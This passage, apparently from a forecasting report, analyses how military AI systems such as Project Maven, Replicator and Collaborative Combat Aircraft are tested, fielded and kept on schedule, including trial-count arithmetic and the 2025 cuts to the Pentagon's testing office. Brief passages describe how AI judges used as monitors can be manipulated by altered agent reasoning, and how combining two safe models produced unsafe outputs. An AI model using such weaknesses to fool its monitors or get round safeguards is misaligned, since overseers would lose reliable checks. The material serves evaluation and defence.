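THAAD, a system for shooting down ballistic missiles, is a better example of haste causing delay. Lockheed, the army's contractor, began testing it in 1995, three years after the contract. The tests failed for years, and the company told Congress that rushed development and poor quality control were to blame. The first system reached the field in 2008, 13 years after testing began. Some tests still failed after software upgrades as late as 2020, and AI systems that depend on frequent updates could have the same problem.

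The Switchblade, a small drone that destroys itself when it hits its target, reached users with faults. The Pentagon fielded it quickly under its Replicator programme, but limited early testing had not prepared it for the jamming in Ukraine, where it performed poorly. A comparison of planned and actual delivery dates would still count it as a success, because it would not measure how the drone performed.

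### The 2025 cuts to the Pentagon's testing office

In the United States the armed services' own test organisations run operational tests, and the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees them. Manufacturers are not allowed to take part, according to *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. Congress created DOT&E in 1983 after scandals over weapons including the M16 rifle, which had malfunctioned in Vietnam.

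Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's memo of 27 May 2025, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), cut the office sharply, limiting it to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. It also ended all contractor support within seven days, although the office could ask for some back after 60 days.

Critics and journalists usually say that the memo cut staff by 74 per cent and the budget by almost 80 per cent. Neither percentage is in the memo, which gives only the new staff numbers and a saving of more than $300 million a year. The size of the staff cut depends on the starting figure:

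| Measure | Before | After | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian and military staff in post | 94 | About 46 | 51% |
| Civilian staff in post | 82 | 30 | 63% |
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 | 76% |

The numbers of staff in post come from Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), and those for authorised posts come from a GAO audit quoted in a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). None of these figures includes contractors, whose number Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* puts at between 100 and 200. The budget figure is easier to reconcile. A saving of $300 million would be 77 per cent of the budget of about $388.8 million that the same magazine gives for fiscal 2025.

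Hegseth argued that the office had taken on redundant work that the law did not require, which slowed the delivery of good weapons to troops. The Pentagon later told Senator Warren that it had relied on a "comprehensive internal review", but it supplied no study, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025). Albon (2025), in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon*, reports a different motive, citing unnamed sources who said that the office's plan to oversee tests of the Golden Dome missile shield had helped trigger the cuts.

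The office's last two directors replied in War on the Rocks (2025) that racing ahead while cutting oversight could leave troops with tools "that fail when it matters most". They wanted a modernised testing organisation that combined new technology with experienced people. CBS News reported that Robert Behler, who ran the office during the first Trump administration, said it would no longer be able to meet its obligations to Congress.

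A year later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) supported part of each side's case. The reorganisation had streamlined some processes but also reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 programmes on its list. Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, sometimes in fields they did not know, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. Staff have an interest in saying this, but the evidence does not rest only on their opinions, because stopping the contractors' work also cut off access to test data for about two months.

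The list itself had shrunk from 265 programmes. There were 2.1 programmes per authorised civilian post before the cuts and 5.8 after them. This is only a rough measure of workload, because not everyone in these posts assesses weapons.

The oversight gap is wider for the middle tier of acquisition, the fast route that suits many AI projects. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts, according to *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026). Some of the office's staff told GAO they feared the services could use the route to avoid certain operational tests.

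Forecasters also lost evidence in August 2026, when the office put its annual test reports, many of which had been public for years, behind a login for Pentagon staff. A defence official said that adversaries could use AI to build profiles of American weaknesses from the reports, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Critics saw the move as another way to avoid scrutiny. The official's worry is plausible, but the existing reports were already unclassified and POGO has republished them, so forecasters will lose more from not seeing future ones.

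These cuts should move forecasts of IOC earlier, because a service may declare it sooner with fewer people able to object. Forecasts of reliable fielding should move later, because more faults will be left for units to find. Reliable fielding will also be harder to prove.

### How many trials reliability takes

The number of trials sets a minimum for how long testing takes. Let R be the chance that a system works in any one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance that it works n times in a row is Rⁿ.

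Testers who see no failures want to rule out the possibility that they were just lucky with a poor system. To be 95 per cent confident that reliability is at least R, they need enough trials that a system with reliability R would produce a clean run no more than 5 per cent of the time:

Rⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(R) ≤ ln(0.05). Since ln(R) is negative, dividing by it reverses the sign:

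n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(R)

For 90 per cent reliability, that is −2.996 ÷ −0.105, or 28.4, so testers need 29 trials. The table also shows how many trials they need if they allow one failure, and how long the failure-free run takes at five realistic trials a week.

| Reliability to show | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure | Time for the clean run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 6 weeks |
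| 99% | 299 | 473 | 14 months |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 11.5 years |

The number of trials needed, n, is roughly 3 / (1 − R), where 1 − R is the permitted failure rate. Cutting that rate to a tenth therefore multiplies the number of trials by about ten.

A system has to be considerably more reliable than the requirement to have a good chance of passing. One that works exactly 90 per cent of the time will get through 29 trials without failure only about once in 20 attempts. One that works 99 per cent of the time fails a tenth as often as the requirement allows, but it still has about a one in four chance of failing at least once and needing more trials, so a schedule with time for exactly 29 trials is optimistic.

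The count also covers only one set of conditions. Suppose an army wants 90 per cent reliability in each of four kinds of terrain, by day and by night, in clear and poor weather. That makes 16 combinations and 464 trials, which would take about 21 months at five a week. Testers can run fewer trials if they have evidence that some conditions do not matter.

A team can run decision-support software on thousands of stored reports overnight, as long as somebody has worked out the right answers to compare with its output. Testing a drone means flying it, and someone has to set up the targets, recover the aircraft and record what happened. Testing against the same 99 per cent target might therefore take weeks for the software and more than a year for the drone.

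### Opponents who look for the failures

The formula assumes that the trials resemble the conditions of use. In war, an enemy can deliberately change those conditions and will try to find the ones in which the system fails.

American marines once got past an AI surveillance camera by disguising themselves as trees or moving under cardboard boxes. Steckler also reports that Russian and Ukrainian forces deceive each other's sensors with inflatable decoys, fake bunkers and cloaks that hide body heat. China is reportedly training soldiers to corrupt an enemy's data and exploit weaknesses in its algorithms.

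Suppose a targeting system works 99 per cent of the time in ordinary conditions but only 40 per cent against a new kind of decoy. Testers who have never seen the decoy could run thousands of trials and measure the 99 per cent accurately. If the enemy then uses the decoy in half of all engagements, the rate falls to (99 + 40) ÷ 2, or about 70 per cent. More trials without the decoy would not have revealed the problem, and would have made the testers more confident in the wrong rate.

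A better defence is red-teaming, in which some testers play the enemy and look for ways to make the system fail. A red team that finds nothing in a month has shown that weaknesses are hard for that team to find in a month. Nobody can turn that result into a 95 per cent confidence level, because the enemy may have more time or better ideas. Test results also go out of date as the enemy adapts, so the testers have to repeat their work even if the system has not changed.

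### What agents do to established tests

An AI agent can change its own conditions of use. Richard and colleagues collected 240 testing practices from 26 American, British and NATO documents on AI and autonomous systems, and interviewed a dozen experts. They identified eight assumptions that the practices make about the system under test, and argue that agents weaken all of them.

| Cluster | What established tests assume | What an agent may do |
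|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can sort behaviour into classes and sample each one | Combine its tools into actions that nobody listed |
| Specifiability | Testers can specify the inputs in advance | Choose its own sources while running |
| Specifiability | The connected systems and tools stay fixed | Gain new tools or helper agents after approval |
| Stability | Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Build each step on the last, so early differences grow |
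| Stability | Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Behave differently because of what it has stored in memory |
| Stability | The objective stays the same | Reorder its priorities as events unfold |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a good guide to the whole | Pass free-form text to other agents, with unpredictable results |
| Supervisability | A person can understand the system and stop it in time | Produce decisions faster than staff can check them |

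One of their examples shows why sorting behaviour into classes can fail. An agent that manages forces proposes moving two units. One is a maintenance unit moving between support areas. The other is protecting the main attack, and moving it would leave the attackers exposed an hour before they set off. A conventional test plan would put both moves in the class "reassign a unit" and might sample only the harmless one.

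In another example, an agent keeps a picture of ships at sea in its memory and passes it to each new watch officer, without separating its own earlier inferences from what the sensors observed. This memory may change how the agent behaves, but nothing in current practice prompts a new test because the software version is the one that already passed.

The assumption about repeated trials bears directly on the count of 299. Suppose testers run 30 scenarios ten times each and see no failures in 300 trials. Ten runs of the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than ten separate scenarios. Statisticians estimate the effective number of trials as:

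effective trials = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

N is the total number of trials, m is the number of runs per scenario, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. If ρ is 0.5, the 300 trials provide about as much evidence as 55 independent ones. By the formula for clean runs, that supports a claim of only about 95 per cent reliability, whereas 300 independent trials would support 99 per cent. Testers can recover some of the lost evidence by using more scenarios with fewer runs each, but writing realistic scenarios takes time.

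### What present methods can support

Richard and colleagues turn the assumptions about specifiability, stability and composability into ten narrower claims that a developer might try to prove. They then look for methods that could supply the evidence, including some from aviation, medicine, finance and self-driving cars.

| Claim | Evidence that methods could supply | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
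| The agent is trusted only for a bounded mission | Scenarios sampled from a declared set of operating conditions, as for self-driving cars | War is much harder to describe in advance than roads and weather |
| Testers can recognise a bad plan even if the final answer looks right | Step-by-step checks of the agent's actions, some by AI judges | AI judges are unreliable and open to manipulation |
| Rules block dangerous actions before they happen | A checker that compares each action with written limits | A broad mission goal is hard to turn into exact rules |
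| Testers can tell real change from random variation | Repeated runs that establish the normal range | A good average can hide serious instability on some tasks |
| Testers can find the cause of a change | Logs, replayed runs and controlled changes to memory | Logs show what the agent used, which may not be the cause |
| Corrections reach every part that relied on the error | Tools that trace and repair dependent records | Harm can build up before the correction arrives |
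| Confidence in the parts carries over to the whole | Tests of the complete team of agents in different arrangements | Practice is immature and covers few scenarios |
| Testers can observe the links between agents | Deliberately distorted messages, and formal records of handovers | Formal handover methods are still emerging |
| Testers can trace a failure to its origin | Known faults, planted to see how far they spread | Checks at each handover miss errors that look well formed |
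| Testers can detect behaviour that emerges only in the group | Continuous measurement of how the agents' behaviour drifts | Nobody has validated the alarm thresholds |

The weakness of AI judges matters because step-by-step checking produces far more material than people can read. In the first set of agent tasks that experts had marked for this purpose, no AI judge did well on every type of task. Judges also changed their verdicts when researchers reworded the marking instructions without changing the meaning. In another study, altering an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent. Richard and colleagues therefore recommend AI judges for exploring and sorting results rather than for certifying a system.

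Testing components separately can also be badly misleading. In one experiment, an attacker who combined two supposedly safe models got unsafe results 43 per cent of the time, compared with less than 3 per cent for each model alone. The experiment did not test a military system, but it shows that approving each component is not enough.

The study does not assess human supervision, because that would require experiments on operators. This is a serious gap, because officials promise that a person will stay in control. An officer who approves almost every recommendation may have stopped checking them. One practical measure is how often operators reject a recommendation, and why.

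The argument is inferred from public documents and research on other kinds of system. Nobody ran the 240 practices on a military agent to see which ones failed, and classified programmes may have solved some of these problems. Many of the proposed methods are also new and untried in military command. Still, the burden is on the developer to show that a test result carries over to the field. The study is a good reason for forecasts of an assured agent to allow time for inventing test methods as well as using them.

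### What the rules require

The Pentagon's main route for buying software is the Software Acquisition Pathway, designed for frequent releases. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, checked whether the pathway's rules are specific enough for AI. They took a hypothetical program that recommends targets from images, radar and intercepted signals, and followed it through the planning documents the pathway requires. For comparison, they did the same with a hypothetical ordinary program that plans fuel-efficient flights.

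The rules were rated on five concerns. "Explicit" meant the rules gave direct instructions, such as a required document or a trigger for a decision. "Partial" meant the guidance was relevant but too vague to apply consistently.

| Concern | Rating for the targeting program | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and assurance | Explicit | The core rules lack the AI-specific part, which is in separate guidance |
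| Data and data rights | Partial | Standards for the origin, labelling and versions of training data |
| Security and traceability | Partial | A record linking each release to its data and model |
| Management after fielding | Partial | Triggers for retraining or renewed approval |
| Human oversight | Partial | A fixed point at which someone checks it |

The rating for testing depends on guidance from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. A program office unaware of that guidance could follow the core rules and still test an AI system as if it were ordinary software. The rules were generally adequate for the flight planner, which suggests that the problem comes from AI rather than the pathway as a whole.

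Federal guidance tells agencies to monitor AI systems after purchase and set standards for new versions, but there is no standard level of decline at which a program office must retrain the model or seek approval again. This gap matters most for a forecast. Two offices could buy the same software, see the same fall in performance and reach opposite decisions, so "assured" would mean different things in different units.

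Lugo and Davis caution that one analyst did all the rating, both programs were hypothetical, and the study covers only the planning phase. The study does not establish whether real program offices fill the gaps themselves. Lugo and Davis recommend a special track for AI within the existing pathway, with the missing triggers written into its planning documents.

India has taken a more general approach. In October 2024 its chief of defence staff, General Anil Chauhan, launched the Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI) framework for the armed forces. Its five principles are reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. On Lugo and Davis's scale, a principle on its own would rate as "partial" at best. It identifies a property to examine, but a project also needs to know who will run the tests, how many trials to run and which changes require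 retesting.

India has a safeguard that does not depend on the framework. The service that will use a system runs its own trials and can refuse the product. These trials take time, so a forecaster who starts from Indian slip ratios should usually add a separate period for them. Even for the Rohini radar, which was a quick case, user trials ended seven months after the laboratory finished.

### How often a changing system needs retesting

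Testing an aircraft once can support years of service. With a general-purpose AI model, the supplier may release a replacement before the testers have finished. Suppose a unit switches to each new model as soon as it comes out, the old evidence does not carry over, and testing takes T months. If a new model arrives every L months, the system is assured for this share of the time:

(L − T) / L

| New model every | Testing takes | Share of time assured |
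|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 4 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 4 months | 33% |
| 6 months | 2 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 6 months or more | Never |

With a six-month release cycle and four months of testing, the unit uses each model for four months before testing is complete and for two months afterwards. If testing takes at least as long as the cycle, the next model always arrives by the time the tests end. Completing the 299 trials given by the clean-run formula in four months takes about 17 a week. At five a week, they would take more than a year, so the unit would never catch up.

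The share also affects any forecast for a fixed date. If there is a 60 per cent chance that ordinary units will be using the system on 1 January 2030, and it is assured for a third of the time it is in use, the chance that it is in use and assured that day is about 20 per cent.

A unit can avoid the gap by keeping the old model until the new one has passed. The system is then always assured, provided the evidence for the old model stays valid, but the model is never new. With L at six months and T at four, each model enters service four months after its release and leaves at ten months old. That seems a small drawback for a supply-planning tool. Commanders may be less patient if the new model is much better or if the enemy already has something similar. The Pentagon's position in the Anthropic case, that it needs new versions, suggests that the pressure to switch sooner will be strong.

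Early access also narrows the gap. A supplier that gives military testers a model three months before release cuts a four-month gap to one month. This works only if the contract provides for it and the supplier doesn't change the model between the early version and the release.

An agent with a memory is harder to fit into the formula because it can change without a new release. L is then the time until its behaviour has moved too far from what the testers saw, and nobody knows that time in advance. A team could regularly clear the memory to restore the tested version, but this would also remove the knowledge that made the agent useful.

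### Testing only what changed

Teams can reduce T by repeating only the tests that a change affects. Suppose a four-month programme spends one month on network security, one on connections to other systems and two on performance. If a new model doesn't affect security or the connections, the team has to repeat only the two months of performance tests. With a new model every six months, this raises the assured share from a third to two-thirds.

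This works best when engineers know what a change can affect. In ordinary software they can often trace it through the code. A new general-purpose model may behave differently on any task, including tasks the supplier did not mean to affect. The team can still keep its evidence about the surrounding software, but it should be wary of skipping performance tests just because the supplier calls an update minor.

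Richard and colleagues suggest rules to settle such questions beforehand. A change-control plan, which American regulators already use for medical devices, lists the modifications a developer may make without new approval, and any other change triggers a review. For agents, the team can also keep a frozen copy of the approved version and regularly give it a sample of the inputs the working agent receives. If the two begin to give different answers, memory or some other change has affected the agent, and the team can investigate before users notice.

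American policy has been slow to adopt this kind of repeated, early testing. In December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations, including testing in repeated cycles and involving testers when a programme first plans its acquisition. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. By August 2026 it had not addressed any of them, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren.

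### Monitoring in use

Monitoring turns everyday use into further trials. A headquarters that uses an assistant 50 times a day reaches 299 uses in six days and 2,995 in 60. Trial counts that would be impractical on a test range become feasible, and the conditions are realistic by definition. DOT&E (2023) raised this possibility in a paper on whether the testing of AI should ever end.

Using a system tests it only if somebody finds out whether it was right. This may be easy for a forecast of supply levels, which can be checked at the next delivery, but it is much harder for a judgement about what an enemy commander intends. Users also suffer the consequences of failures, so monitoring a system in use suits tasks where errors do little harm and someone can correct them, and is a poor way to discover faults such as a weapon confusing buses with armoured vehicles.

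The more outputs a unit checks, the sooner it will notice a decline in performance. Suppose a system's error rate rises from 1 to 5 per cent. If staff check 20 outputs a day, the errors they find will rise from about one a week to seven, and they should notice within a week or two. If they check only ten outputs a week, the errors they find will rise from one every ten weeks to one every two weeks, and they could take months to be sure that anything has changed, while the official record would still list the system as assured.

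The amount of testing should also depend on how serious a failure would be. Steckler accepts that an advanced fighter may need years of evaluation, while forces can test cheap drones in the field and update them quickly, as Ukraine does. A soldier there told him that if a drone fails, "we simply stop using it." That rule is sensible for a cheap drone with a human pilot, but less useful for an agent built into a headquarters' daily work, because the staff may not know that it has failed and may by then have no other way of doing the job.

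Richard and colleagues recommend giving any uncertainty that no test can remove an expiry date and a named person responsible for it. A forecaster can easily look for both. If an official promises an assured AI system by 2028 but the programme has no rule for when its evidence expires, the promise covers the first approval at most.

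## How military AI programmes have kept their dates so far

Older weapons programmes suggest that most projects will miss their first date, and that software for analysts will come closer to its date than software that steers a vehicle. Few military AI programmes have both a published first date and a published result, but those that do allow a rough check on this forecast.

### Two early forecasts

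In 1983 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, began a ten-year programme called Strategic Computing. Its military goals were a self-driving land vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a battle-management system for the navy. DARPA spent about $1 billion on the programme. The vehicle could follow roads and move slowly across short stretches of open ground, but DARPA ended that project well before the ten years were up. The navy software got further, and staff at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters used an early program to help reassign ships.

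Congress set more exact targets in a defence act of October 2000. A third of American deep-strike aircraft, which attack targets far behind the front, were to be unmanned by 2010, and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. In 2010 the deep-strike fleet had no unmanned aircraft. The air force had many Predator and Reaper drones, but these were slow aircraft that pilots flew by remote control where air defences were weak. In 2015 the army had many small bomb-disposal robots but no unmanned combat vehicles in its regular units.

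Congress allowed about ten years for the aircraft, and 26 have now passed, so the slip ratio is at least 2.6. For ground vehicles it is at least 1.7. These ratios deserve little weight in a base rate because a fleet-wide goal has no single design, budget or project office behind it. They do show why it is worth checking whether anyone has a plan for reaching an official target.

### Project Maven

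In the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)*, dated 26 April 2017, Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work gave a new team the narrow first task of fielding software to help analysts go through drone video in the campaign against the Islamic State group. That July the team's chief, Colonel Drew Cukor, promised to field algorithms by the end of the year, according to the department's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*. The algorithms would look for 38 classes of object.

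The team met its end-of-year deadline. Allen (2017) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that analysts supporting real drone missions had the first algorithms in early December. The deadline was about eight months after Work's memo, and the team took a little over seven, which gives a slip ratio of about 0.9.

Several things made this easier than building a radar. Outside experts had advised the Pentagon to start with a narrow problem that had plenty of data and in which an occasional mistake would not cost lives. Companies had already developed the basic technology, and the drones were already flying. The team still had to label more than 150,000 images by hand and build its own computing clusters, but it did both while writing the software. Analysts tried unfinished versions and told the developers what was going wrong.

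The first version was also limited, which made the early date easier to keep. A week into combat trials, it could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. At that accuracy, analysts would have had to check what it marked.

### From drone video to the Iran war

Maven then grew into a much larger product. In 2017 Cukor hoped that one analyst would do the work of two or three, and said that AI would not be selecting targets "any time soon". The Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, now combines satellite images, drone video, radar and other sources on one map. It marks possible targets and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike them, and a person orders the strike. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army targeting cell of about 20 people matched a cell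 of more than 2,000 from the Iraq war, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*.

Maven Smart System had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, according to CSIS. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. Some of them may rarely open the program, but officials describe commands asking to join, which is better evidence of adoption than a launch announcement.

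The best-known measure of Maven's effect is how many targets the military can process in a day. Steckler gives fewer than 100 before computer vision, 1,000 with it, and 5,000 after the addition of Anthropic's Claude. CSIS reports the same two increases, and GZERO Media (2026) reports the second. These figures all seem to come from the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* or from an unnamed official at the agency that analyses satellite images for the Pentagon, so the agreement between reports does little to confirm them.

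American forces struck 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the Iran war, or about 342 a day. That is 7 per cent of the reported capacity to process 5,000 targets a day. Many processed targets are never struck, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the gap suggests that processing speed no longer limited the campaign. The speed did not bring victory either. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that leaders had confused speed and scale with military success.

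Speed can also leave too little time for checking. If 20 people working eight-hour shifts had to review 5,000 targets in a day, they would have less than two minutes per target. Manson warns that the military's ability to cross-check is eroding, according to GZERO Media.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September 2026 that the department was very good at tactical uses of AI but not at connecting its supply data, which it would have to do in a war lasting several months. Another official, James Mazol, named secure computing as one of the biggest constraints, because the Pentagon cannot train models on classified data in commercial data centres. A forecast for Maven should therefore specify which function it covers, since targeting may be years ahead of logistics.

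The Pentagon was slow to make Maven a permanent programme. In October 2022 an official complained that Congress was holding up its transfer (Demarest, 2022, *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*). It was March 2026 before Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Maven Smart System to become a programme of record, which is a formally approved programme with its own place in the budget. He set a deadline of 30 September, the end of the fiscal year. Meeting that deadline would still mean the change took more than nine years from Work's memo, whereas the first analysts had software within eight months.

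### How well Maven performs

By December 2017 forces were using Maven in operations, and by 2026 ordinary units were using it routinely. To count as reliably fielded, it must also perform as required, and there is little public evidence that it does.

Bloomberg reported in 2024, according to the news site Nordot, that soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven managed about 60 per cent, and 30 per cent in snow. Maven's rates are lower than the 80 per cent from 2017, but the tests covered different objects and images, so the difference does not show that the software got worse. Neither test covered the version that forces used against Iran.

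The favourable accounts are also less independent than they look. Gregory Allen wrote the 2017 article and co-wrote the CSIS one, which draws on Palantir's documentation.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes a case in which the software was used beyond its first task. In 2019 American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, in Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men, and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. He said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected the claim that it had harmed civilians and never released the results of a second review.

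The team had picked its original task because mistakes would do little harm. Less than two years after the first delivery, a commander was using the software's output to decide what to attack. Tests of how well it counted cars would have been poor evidence that it could help choose targets, even if the code had stayed the same.

Shabibi also looked at Somalia, where American forces began using Maven in December 2017, and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. Civilian harm rose, but the Pentagon keeps secret how many strikes relied on Maven, so outsiders cannot tell whether Maven contributed.

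In 2026 the Pentagon also ordered the removal of Claude, which had supplied Maven's language functions. CSIS could not establish which model would replace it. Testers would need to repeat any tests of those functions with a new model.

### Replicator

On 28 August 2023, Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, announced Replicator, a Pentagon plan to field "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous drones within 18 to 24 months, partly to offset China's larger numbers of ships and missiles. The deadline was therefore August 2025 at the latest. By that summer units had received only hundreds, according to a former defence official cited in the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026). The Washington Times (2025) reports that the exact number is classified. If "multiple thousands" means at least 2,000, the Pentagon delivered less than half of what it promised.

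Some officials gave a more positive account. *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline* (Maher, 2025) reports that the project's former director said it had been on track when he left a few months earlier. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, relayed a similar assurance from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that ran the project. MeriTalk reported that thousands more drones were on contract. The Pentagon had probably ordered thousands of drones by August 2025, but units did not have thousands by then, so a forecast's accuracy would have depended on whether it counted drones ordered or drones held by units.

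The reasons for the shortfall are uncertain. Technology was probably not the main one, since the Pentagon mostly chose products that companies already made, such as the Switchblade 600 attack drone and the Ghost-X reconnaissance drone. Money came slowly, and in February 2024, nearly six months into the schedule, the Pentagon was still asking Congress to let it move $300 million from other programmes. The analyst Bill Greenwalt had told a House committee in October 2023 that the Pentagon's buying system could meet such a timetable only in very limited circumstances. Some possible suppliers called the Pentagon's approach "very disorganized and confusing".

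Manufacturing capacity may also have been a limit. Steckler writes that mass-producing autonomous drones in the United States would require a huge expansion of manufacturing and the development of substitutes for Chinese components, since none exist yet.

Even if every drone had been delivered on time, that would have been weak evidence about AI, because a count of deliveries doesn't measure how many drones could coordinate with one another. The Pentagon hired seven companies to supply software for autonomy and control, and one official expected the second batch of purchases to focus on software that lets drones work together. The Congressional Research Service thinks such swarming would probably need further advances in AI or communications.

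Replicator's slip ratio is above 1, but outsiders cannot tell by how much while the drone count stays secret. Officials were still working out who would look after the drones, and DefenseScoop (2025) found many open questions about the systems' transfer to the armed services.

Supporters credit the project with changing how the Pentagon buys new technology, a claim that can be checked against how its successors do. The Pentagon launched a second phase in September 2024, to defend against small drones, and announced its first purchase in January 2026, more than 15 months later. That is quick for the Pentagon, but one purchase is not enough to show that its way of buying has changed.

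### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme is developing jet-powered drones that will fly alongside crewed fighters and carry missiles or sensors. Of the AI programmes with published dates, it is most like the aircraft projects in the audits, and so far it is ahead of schedule.

On 17 June 2026 the air force awarded production contracts to General Atomics and Anduril, four months early. It had chosen the two companies in April 2024, so the step took 26 months instead of the planned 30, a ratio of about 0.87. The contracts cover three production lots and should bring at least 150 aircraft by the end of the decade, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force picks Anduril, General Atomics to build first operational CCA drones*. But the air force cannot order the first lot until Congress approves its 2027 budget, in which it has asked for $996.5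 million to start buying the aircraft.

The test record for 2026 is busy:

- **April:** A General Atomics prototype crashed in California because its autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company changed the software, and flights resumed about a month later.
- **July:** Anduril's aircraft fired an air-to-air missile.
- **October:** An F-22 pilot gave an Anduril drone high-level instructions in flight, as Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, reports.
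- **November:** CCAs flew in formation for the first time and practised long-range air combat, using software from the company Shield AI, according to Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*. The General Atomics aircraft also fired its first missile.
- **December:** Two aircraft of each type left Nevada for Florida, about 1,785 miles away, to join Emerald Flag, their first large exercise.

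Both missile shots were at digital targets, not real aircraft, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026). They showed that the drone can release a missile safely, which is a necessary step. The questions for Emerald Flag are also basic. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, who helps run the unit preparing the drones for service, asked in September whether the radio and the button for designating a target work, according to Trevithick and Altman (2026), in *USAF 'Fighter Drones' Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*. Bartlett thought that the trust pilots gained would matter as much as the technical answers. The air force says it will release only limited details afterwards.

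The larger uncertainty is the software that will fly the missions, for which the air force had not chosen a supplier when it ordered the airframes. Anduril, Shield AI and Collins Aerospace are competing in two six-month rounds, and the air force plans to pick a main supplier by summer 2027. It will judge the first round by how close each company has come to meeting the requirements for initial operational capability, so it does not expect the software to be ready yet.

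Finished airframes for India's Tejas Mk1A are waiting for radar and weapons software. American factories that build airframes first could end up in the same position.

The air force has tried to prevent this by separating the software from the aircraft. It owns a common design standard that lets any approved company's software run on either aircraft, and it holds contracts with six software companies, so it can switch between them. It will pay the full licence fee only if the software meets operators' needs, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. Collins has worked with General Atomics' aircraft and Shield AI with Anduril's, which suggests the standard works at least for test flights. The Mk1A had no comparable choice of suppliers for its radar software. Even with the standard, it still takes time to show that a drone will behave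 well in combat.

The production targets are also steep. On a hypothetical schedule with deliveries from January 2028 to December 2030, reaching 150 aircraft would take about four a month. Trevithick and Altman report a further goal of at least 500 by 2032. If both dates refer to the end of the year, the factories would have to deliver at least 350 more in 24 months, or about 15 a month. The air force ultimately wants about 1,000.

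### Programmes outside the United States

India has the best-documented case outside the United States, a long-endurance drone that DRDO was due to finish in August 2016 and that still fell short of its requirement in 2020. The drone is better evidence about airframes and sensors than about AI, because a remotely piloted aircraft can be very late without having any autonomy. In July 2022 the defence minister, Rajnath Singh, launched 75 newly developed AI products on one day. A forecaster could count them as at most 75 demonstrations. Finding out how many reached ordinary units would take an audit like the CAG's of the armament and engineering laboratories, which found that about a quarter of closed projects went into production.

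Britain's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 promised a "digital targeting web" in 2027, backed by more than £1 billion. The web is supposed to pass targets found by one service's sensors quickly to another service's weapons. The date has not arrived, and the promise does not define what would count as delivery. Linking one drone to one artillery battery might count, and so might a network covering all the armed forces. The Pentagon has pursued the same idea since 2019. In April 2025 GAO found that the Pentagon still had no framework for guiding the work and had not specified or tracked progress towards concrete goals, according to CSIS. Britain's forces are smaller, which should mean fewer systems to connect, but a forecaster would need to know which links are due in 2027 before putting a probability on the date.

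Uncrewed combat aircraft elsewhere have kept fairly well to their early schedules. Boeing's Australian branch planned to fly the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, a drone for the Royal Australian Air Force, in 2020 and flew it in February 2021. In 2026 the MQ-28 took part in Valiant Shield, a large Pacific exercise, before the American CCAs had joined any such exercise. In Turkey, Baykar flew its Kızılelma jet drone in December 2022, ahead of a 2023 target. Private companies designed both aircraft, so neither programme is fully state-led.

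China's GJ-11 stealth drone first flew in 2013 and appeared in a Beijing parade in 2019. China has not published a promised service date for it, so it has no slip ratio. Leaving it out of a reference class may bias the class, because secretive programmes could be better or worse than those that announce their dates.

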